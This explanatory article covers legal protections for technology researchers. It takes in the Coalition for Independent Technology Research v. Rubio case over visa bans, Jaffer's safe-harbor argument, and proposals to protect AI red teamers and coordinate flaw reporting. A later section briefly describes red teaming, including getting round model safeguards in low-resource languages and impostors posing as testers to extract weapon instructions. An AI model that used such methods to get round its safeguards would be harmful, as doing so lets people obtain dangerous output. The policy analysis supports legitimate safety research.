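On December 23 Rubio announced that he was barring Ahmed and four other people from the country:

- Clare Melford, whose Global Disinformation Index rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation
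- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps targets of online abuse to get it taken down
- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk in 2024 that X could face penalties under European law

Rubio said the five had led efforts to "coerce" American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints, and that the department was ready to add others to the list if they did not "reverse course". Ahmed went to court in New York, where a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

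The government's rationale is that foreigners should not help to decide what Americans may say online. BTPM (2025), a public broadcaster in New York State, reported a statement defending the cable on the grounds that Trump did not want other Americans to suffer as he had when the platforms suspended his accounts in 2021.

Foreign regulators are a legitimate concern, because one with the power to fine a platform can push it to remove posts that are lawful in the United States. But Ahmed and the HateAid leaders had no such power. They could publish research, complain and try to persuade, as Americans who want less moderation also do. Carrie DeCell, the Institute's lawyer, said that people who study misinformation are doing what the First Amendment was designed to protect, and called the policy "incoherent and unconstitutional".

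### The Coalition's case

The Institute and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit legal group, sued Rubio and two other cabinet members on March 9, 2026. Their client, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, has about 500 members in 47 countries. Researchers founded it in 2022 after Facebook's dispute with Edelson and McCoy. Its members include CCDH and the Global Disinformation Index. Jaffer is one of the Coalition's lawyers, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026), but DeCell argued the motion and has made most of the Institute's public statements on the case.

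The Coalition made three claims:

- **First Amendment.** The government was punishing one side of a public debate and using threats to silence people it could not lawfully silence directly.
- **Vagueness.** Nobody could tell what "complicit in censoring Americans" covered. The First Amendment forbids censorship only by the government, so the phrase has no settled meaning for a private researcher.
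- **Administrative law.** The policy was arbitrary, violated the Constitution and exceeded Rubio's powers under the immigration statute.

On July 14 Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He first had to decide whether there was a single policy. The government argued that the May memorandum concerned only visas and that Rubio had made a separate, individual decision about Ahmed. Courts have very little power to review such decisions, so this argument could have ended the case. But Rubio had based the decision on the objectives of the May policy in his own paperwork, and his under secretary had told Congress that Ahmed was "one of the targets". Boasberg concluded that there was one policy, which the department enforced through both visas and deportation.

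The government also said that the Coalition had suffered no injury, because it holds no visa and its members were merely anxious. But the evidence of harm was fairly specific. Noncitizen members had refused to put their names on the Coalition's report on the state of their field. Some living in the United States had skipped its 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared they could not get back in. The Coalition had suspended its American events and was splitting its next summit between two countries, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars. It had also shelved workshops on getting access to platform data. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) included artificial intelligence researchers among those worried about the immigration consequences of publishing.

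Much of this evidence comes from the Coalition's own director, who had an interest in the outcome. But two noncitizen researchers gave similar accounts in sworn statements, and Rubio had publicly warned others in the field to change course. Boasberg found that people who do the same work as those already on the list do not have to speculate that they are at risk.

The Coalition's First Amendment claim had to meet a demanding test because it challenged the whole policy. The Coalition had to show that the policy's unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with its lawful ones. Boasberg accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in the United States. The action against the Brazilian justice fitted that description, and he called Breton's case "at most a closer case". He placed the cable, which applied to every covered visa applicant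 with the targeted work history, and the action against the nonprofit leaders among the unconstitutional uses.

Boasberg found that the policy discriminated by viewpoint, since a noncitizen who campaigned for less moderation had no comparable reason to worry. The government's lawyer replied that people who merely advocate moderation, with no link to a foreign government, had "nothing to fear". When Boasberg asked how that fitted the five people Rubio had just barred, the lawyer said that he lacked the full records and that it would be unfair to judge the policy by those cases. The answer was damaging because the department had publicly presented the five as examples of what the policy was for.

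The government's best argument was that courts defer to the executive on immigration and usually require only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. Boasberg held that the precedents for this deference did not settle the case, because the policy also burdened an American organization and people already living in the country. He added that the policy would probably fail even the lenient test, because the government cannot make protected research a legitimate ground for exclusion by calling it censorship.

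The judge found a probable First Amendment violation and therefore a probable violation of administrative law, which forbids agencies from acting unconstitutionally. He did not decide the vagueness claim, the coercion theory, or whether the government may deport Ahmed.

The judge issued a stay rather than an injunction. Congress has barred lower courts from issuing broad injunctions against the deportation laws, but three weeks earlier the federal appeals court in Washington had held that the bar does not extend to stays. The stay protects people outside the Coalition as well as its members. The immigration law firm Fragomen advises that, while the stay lasts, no one should be denied a visa or lose one because of work in these fields. The government can still review applicants' social media posts under a separate program.

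The two sides then disagreed about how much Boasberg had suspended. In August the Coalition asked him to clarify the order, and he granted part of the request on October 1. On November 4 he ruled that the stay also covers a disputed "paragraph 8", according to the docket in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The docket lists no appeal.

If the government appeals, the part of the ruling on visas looks more vulnerable than the part on deportation. Katsas (2026), a judge on the appeals court in Washington, wrote in June that the First Amendment does not protect the speech of foreigners abroad, though he was writing only for himself, in a case about economic sanctions. Boasberg's reasoning partly avoids this problem because it relies on the rights of an American organization, but a court that shared Katsas's view might still give the government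 more room to refuse visas than to deport residents.

### Why a safe harbor would not help

CCDH defeated X's suit in March 2024, and 21 months later Rubio found Ahmed deportable, citing CCDH's research and campaigns. A safe harbor could have spared CCDH at least part of the lawsuit, but it would not have prevented Rubio's finding. He needed only to make a determination about foreign policy, and did not have to show that anyone had scraped a website, broken a contract or entered a computer without permission.

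The conditions of a safe harbor concern how researchers collect and handle data. A noncitizen could meet all of them and still be at risk under Rubio's policy because of her conclusions or recommendations. The department cited, among its grounds for its December actions, a petition asking for researchers' access to platform data, which PATA would provide.

Congress could write a separate protection into immigration law, as it has already done once. The statute that Rubio used bars the government from excluding or deporting people for beliefs, statements or associations that would be lawful in the United States. But the Secretary of State can override that rule if he personally determines that a person's presence would compromise a compelling foreign policy interest and notifies four congressional committees. The Coalition argues that Rubio exceeded even this authority, a claim Boasberg has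 not yet had to decide.

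## Jaffer's democratic argument, from Facebook's algorithms to AI models

A federal safe harbor would give people who study social media a protection that people who study banks or drug companies do not have. Jaffer explained why he supports this protection in "Digital Journalism and the New Public Square", a lecture he gave at Vanderbilt Law School on October 30, 2018, twelve weeks after the letter to Facebook.

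### Scrutiny of government and scrutiny of platforms

The argument starts from the power that a few companies have over speech. They "dictate which kinds of interactions are possible and which aren't", Jaffer said, according to Vanderbilt Law School's report of the lecture. They also decide which speech to make prominent and which to suppress. Companies that shape public debate shape whole societies, so he thinks journalism and research about them are "of special social value". The law already gives special protection to work that scrutinizes the government, and at Vanderbilt he said that work on the platforms should get similar protection. The abstract for a lecture of the same name, York University's *The 'Or 'Emet Lecture*, presents this as a question.

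American law protects scrutiny of government in at least two ways. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court made it very hard for public officials to win libel suits against their critics. PATA's duty to share data resembles the Freedom of Information Act, while the safe harbor is closer to *Sullivan* because it limits lawsuits against the people doing the scrutiny.

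The comparison with government is imperfect. A government can tax and imprison people, whereas someone who dislikes Facebook can leave, and Facebook has First Amendment rights. But Facebook still affects people who leave or never join, because they live under officials its users helped elect. The public also can't vote a company's owners out. Katy Glenn Bass, research director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, made this point in an Institute statement when Meta ended its fact-checking program in January 2025, saying that many of the biggest platforms belong to billionaires "who are not accountable to us". The differences between Facebook and a government matter most for laws that force companies to disclose information. A safe harbor only limits a company's power to sue, so a fairly loose analogy with government is enough to justify it.

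Jaffer opened the Vanderbilt lecture with the Cambridge Analytica story. The day before the *Guardian* published it, Facebook threatened in a letter to sue the newspaper. Jaffer thought terms of service were probably a greater obstacle than such letters. The *Guardian* already had its story when the letter came, but a reporter who obeys terms that ban digital tools may never find one. Jaffer said that studying Facebook without those tools is "like trying to study the ocean without leaving the shore". This slightly overstates the problem, since reporters also learn about companies from insiders, as the *Guardian* did from a former Cambridge Analytica employee, though they cannot count on an insider coming forward.

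### The request for a study of January 6

Jaffer applied the argument to a case in early 2021. Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and had asked its Oversight Board to review the decision. Facebook had set up the Board, a panel of civic leaders, free-speech experts and scholars, to rule on its content decisions, mostly on whether it was right to remove specific posts. In February the Knight First Amendment Institute asked the Board not to rule until Facebook had commissioned an independent study of how the platform's design might have contributed to the attack.

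Jaffer and Glenn Bass (2021) gave the reasons in an opinion article. They wrote that Facebook influences public debate less by removing posts than through its ranking algorithms, its rules on what people can share and the tools it gives political advertisers. Facebook had excluded all of these from the Board's remit. They saw this as more than a gap in the Board's powers, because a post's danger depends partly on how fast it spreads, who sees it and what else those people have seen.

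Suppose a politician writes that an election was stolen. The post may do little harm if 10,000 followers read it alongside a rebuttal from election officials, but it may be dangerous if ranking software shows it to ten million people who have seen similar claims for months and no rebuttals. A board that can examine only the post and its author will attribute the danger to the author. It may be right to suspend him, but nothing will prompt it to ask why the software showed the post to those people, and once it has ruled, the public will probably lose interest in that question.

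The Institute also told the Board that Facebook should adopt "a heavy presumption in favor of leaving political speech up". This fits with the request for a study, because a company that can slow a post's spread has less need to silence the person who wrote it.

The request had two problems. A serious study might have taken a year or more, and Trump would have stayed suspended without a ruling in the meantime, an awkward thing for a free-speech organization to ask for. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comments on Trump Ban to Oversight Board* took the more conventional view that the Board should judge case by case because context matters. The second problem was that Jaffer and Glenn Bass stated as fact some of what the study was supposed to investigate, writing that Facebook's algorithms had "shunted" users into echo chambers. They had good reason to suspect this, but, as they themselves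 complained, outsiders had little means of measuring it.

The Board ruled anyway in May. It upheld the suspension but criticized Facebook for making it indefinite without any standard, and gave the company six months to reconsider, according to Good Authority's *Yes, Facebook's Oversight Board upheld Trump's suspension. But here's the bigger issue*. It also recommended that Facebook investigate its own role in the events of January 6. Jaffer called the ruling "thoughtful and persuasive" and welcomed the recommendation. Glenn Bass was more guarded, noting in the Knight First Amendment Institute's statement that Facebook did not consider the Board's recommendations binding.

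In June, Facebook set January 2023 as the end date for the suspension and stopped automatically leaving up world leaders' posts. It mostly rejected the study. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's response, Jaffer called this "telling and disappointing" and objected to the company's suggestion that its users bore all the responsibility for spreading disinformation.

The outcome supports his original worry. Facebook acted on the part of the ruling about one speaker but largely declined the part about its own design. Two months later it suspended the accounts of Edelson and McCoy, who were studying the attack from outside the company. Even a safe harbor for such work could not have replaced the study, since only people with access to Facebook's internal records could have learned why its engineers made their choices.

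### Safe harbors for testing AI

Jaffer has said very little in public about AI models. None of the work listed on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page carries his name. In October 2026, he said of the White House's exclusion of reporters that "democracy requires an informed public, and that an informed public requires an independent press", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. His colleagues and outside researchers have extended the argument to AI.

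Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and five co-authors did so in March 2024, in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. One of the five was Arvind Narayanan, whom the Institute represented in the 2018 request to Facebook. The post summarizes a longer 2024 paper of the same title by 23 authors. The paper cites the Institute's white paper on platforms and warns that AI companies could repeat the platforms' transparency failures.

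Red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. Independent testers have found, for example, that some models' safeguards are easier to get around in languages for which the developers had little training data. Testers can only discover this by asking for something the model should refuse. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibit such requests, and a company can close the account of anyone who makes them. Unlike scraping, which breaks a platform's rules about how people may collect information, red teaming often requires breaking rules about what a model may produce.

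The authors asked companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would be a promise not to sue good-faith researchers under the CFAA or Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A technical safe harbor would protect testers from account closures and other technical penalties, such as limits on how many requests they can send. In return, testers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and follow the company's policy for reporting flaws. In a dispute, they would have to justify their conduct afterwards.

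The evidence that companies might sue is fairly thin. The post mentions past uses of the CFAA against security researchers and OpenAI's claim that the *New York Times* had in effect hacked its model while gathering evidence for a copyright suit, but neither is a lawsuit against an independent safety tester. Account closure is the more immediate threat, because a researcher who loses an account may be unable to continue any of her other work on that model. The proposal would protect researchers against account closure, which the Institute's draft statute would not, but it relies on voluntary promises that companies can withdraw.

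A year later, in *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, Farid Johnson summarized *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper she wrote with 33 others. According to the paper, many researchers who find a flaw don't report it because they fear the legal consequences or don't know whom to tell. Others tell only one developer, although the same flaw may affect several companies' models.

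The paper proposes coordinated flaw reporting. Testers would follow a checklist for responsible research and reporting, developers would protect them and accept their reports, and a shared system would send each report to every company affected. Farid Johnson wrote that the recommendations would require developers to offer safe harbors, which goes further than the voluntary commitments of 2024. The paper also recommends that governments favor AI systems that outsiders have tested when buying AI. This could work without a new regulator, at least for companies that want government contracts.

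Researchers have now built part of the system, a working demonstration called FLARE-AI, after trying out their ideas with hundreds of red teamers at DEF CON, a hackers' conference. They describe it in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

### What developers and legislators offer

No federal statute requires AI companies to allow independent testing, so in 2026 testers still depend largely on each company's terms. When Longpre and his co-authors compared policies in 2024, several companies protected research on conventional security problems, such as account break-ins, but not research on bias or harmful advice. OpenAI had extended its protection to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed stress testing without making an explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right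 to decide whether a security researcher had acted in good faith. The 2018 request would have left Facebook with the same power over its critics.

Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201, with support from the Justice Department and some members of Congress. They got only part of what they wanted, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The Office considers exemptions every three years, and the next round is due in 2027. An exemption would remove only one legal risk and would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account.

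States have done more to make companies disclose information than to protect testers. Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether they used synthetic data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, but a federal court refused. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the court reasoned that the law probably regulates only commercial speech because it gives people information they need to choose between competing models. The government has more room to regulate commercial speech than political speech.

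xAI appealed, and in July the Institute filed a brief defending the law. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, Stephany Kim, a legal fellow there, said that the companies building these systems should not also decide "what the public gets to know about them". This is close to Jaffer's argument of 2018, although he was not among the lawyers on the brief. A summary of training data may help a tester decide what to look for, but it cannot tell her how the model behaves.

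The Institute has also opposed federal attempts to override state laws like this one. In November 2025, when the House and the White House were considering such a measure, Farid Johnson called it "a shortsighted mistake with long-lasting consequences", according to the Institute's *Knight Institute Opposes Government's Proposal to Preempt State AI Regulations*. She asked for federal rules that would "protect and promote research into AI safety and trustworthiness". Overriding the state laws without passing such rules would leave the public with less information and give testers no new protection.

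### Where AI models differ from platforms

A researcher whom Facebook has banned can still read some public pages, but chatbot conversations are mostly private, with no public feed to scrape. Without an account, a tester can learn very little firsthand about a proprietary model, although anyone can test a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A legal safe harbor alone therefore helps AI testers less than it helps platform researchers. PATA's safe harbor in particular would not help AI testers much, because Coons's 2025 version covers services that are mainly forums for users' content, and a chatbot is not one.

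In other respects AI models are easier to study. A tester with an account can ask a chatbot the same medical question a thousand times, in two languages, and compare the answers. This requires no one else's data, so the privacy objection to the Facebook proposal is much weaker. But the experiment will not show what real users ask or how the answers affect them. Volunteers could donate their chat histories, as Ad Observer's volunteers donated ads, but those histories might contain medical or family secrets and would require at least as much care as a Facebook feed.

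Platforms also use AI to rank and moderate posts. Burnat and Davidson (2026) argue in *The Accountability Paradox* that platforms have restricted outside access as they have relied more on AI. They examined X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta from 2018 to 2024 and matched eight AI launches with restrictions that came at the same time or within the next six months. X, for instance, ended free access to its data interface in 2023 and began charging up to $5,000 a month.

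The restrictions are real, but their link to AI is doubtful. Large platforms introduce AI features so often that almost any restriction will come soon before or after one, and companies had other reasons, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the money they could make by selling data. One of the eight "restrictions" was a program X launched in 2021 that gave academics access to up to ten million posts a month.

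#### Misuse by supposed testers

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime could claim to be testing the chatbot. Longpre and his co-authors reply that a safe harbor would protect only people who obey the law and report what they find, and that strict terms deter honest researchers more than criminals. This reply defends the legal safe harbor well, because a company could still sue an impostor after discovering the deception.

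It is a weaker defense of the technical one. When a platform researcher collects posts, rules about storage and publication can prevent most of the harm. But when a test gets a model to produce workable instructions for making a weapon, the tester has them immediately, and a later finding of bad faith can't undo that. The company therefore has to decide while the requests are coming in whether to close the account.

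The authors concede that the main difficulty is telling researchers apart from malicious users. They suggest that independent third parties could help by reviewing some cases in advance and others after a suspension. It would make sense to reserve advance review for the most dangerous subjects. A tester looking for bias in hiring advice should not need anyone's approval, but one testing whether a model will help with biological weapons probably should. Advance review would bring back some of the need for permission that Jaffer's campaign set out to remove, but an independent reviewer would have less reason than the company to refuse an embarrassing project.

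#### Whether findings change conduct

Even a well-protected researcher can only publish what she finds, and the company may ignore it. In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay for the Institute, Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang argue that AI risk management is turning into a set of technical routines that suit large companies and do too little to reduce harm. A flaw-reporting system could become one of these routines if developers collected reports but fixed only the flaws that cost little to fix.

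A company is probably more likely to fix a problem that costs it money. A developer has strong reason to block a trick that makes its chatbot produce sexual images of real people, because the images bring lawsuits and bad publicity. It has much less reason to fix a tendency to flatter users if flattery keeps them coming back. The January 6 study resembled the second case, because it might have found problems with the ranking system that Facebook's business depended on.

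The same objection applies to disclosure by the companies. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who filed a brief in support of California's law, called transparency "the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling" in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Jaffer's argument is compatible with this view. In 2021 he and Glenn Bass wanted public attention on Facebook's design partly because they thought regulation was needed to bring the company's practices into line with the public interest. To regulate that design, legislators would first have had to know which parts of it did harm.
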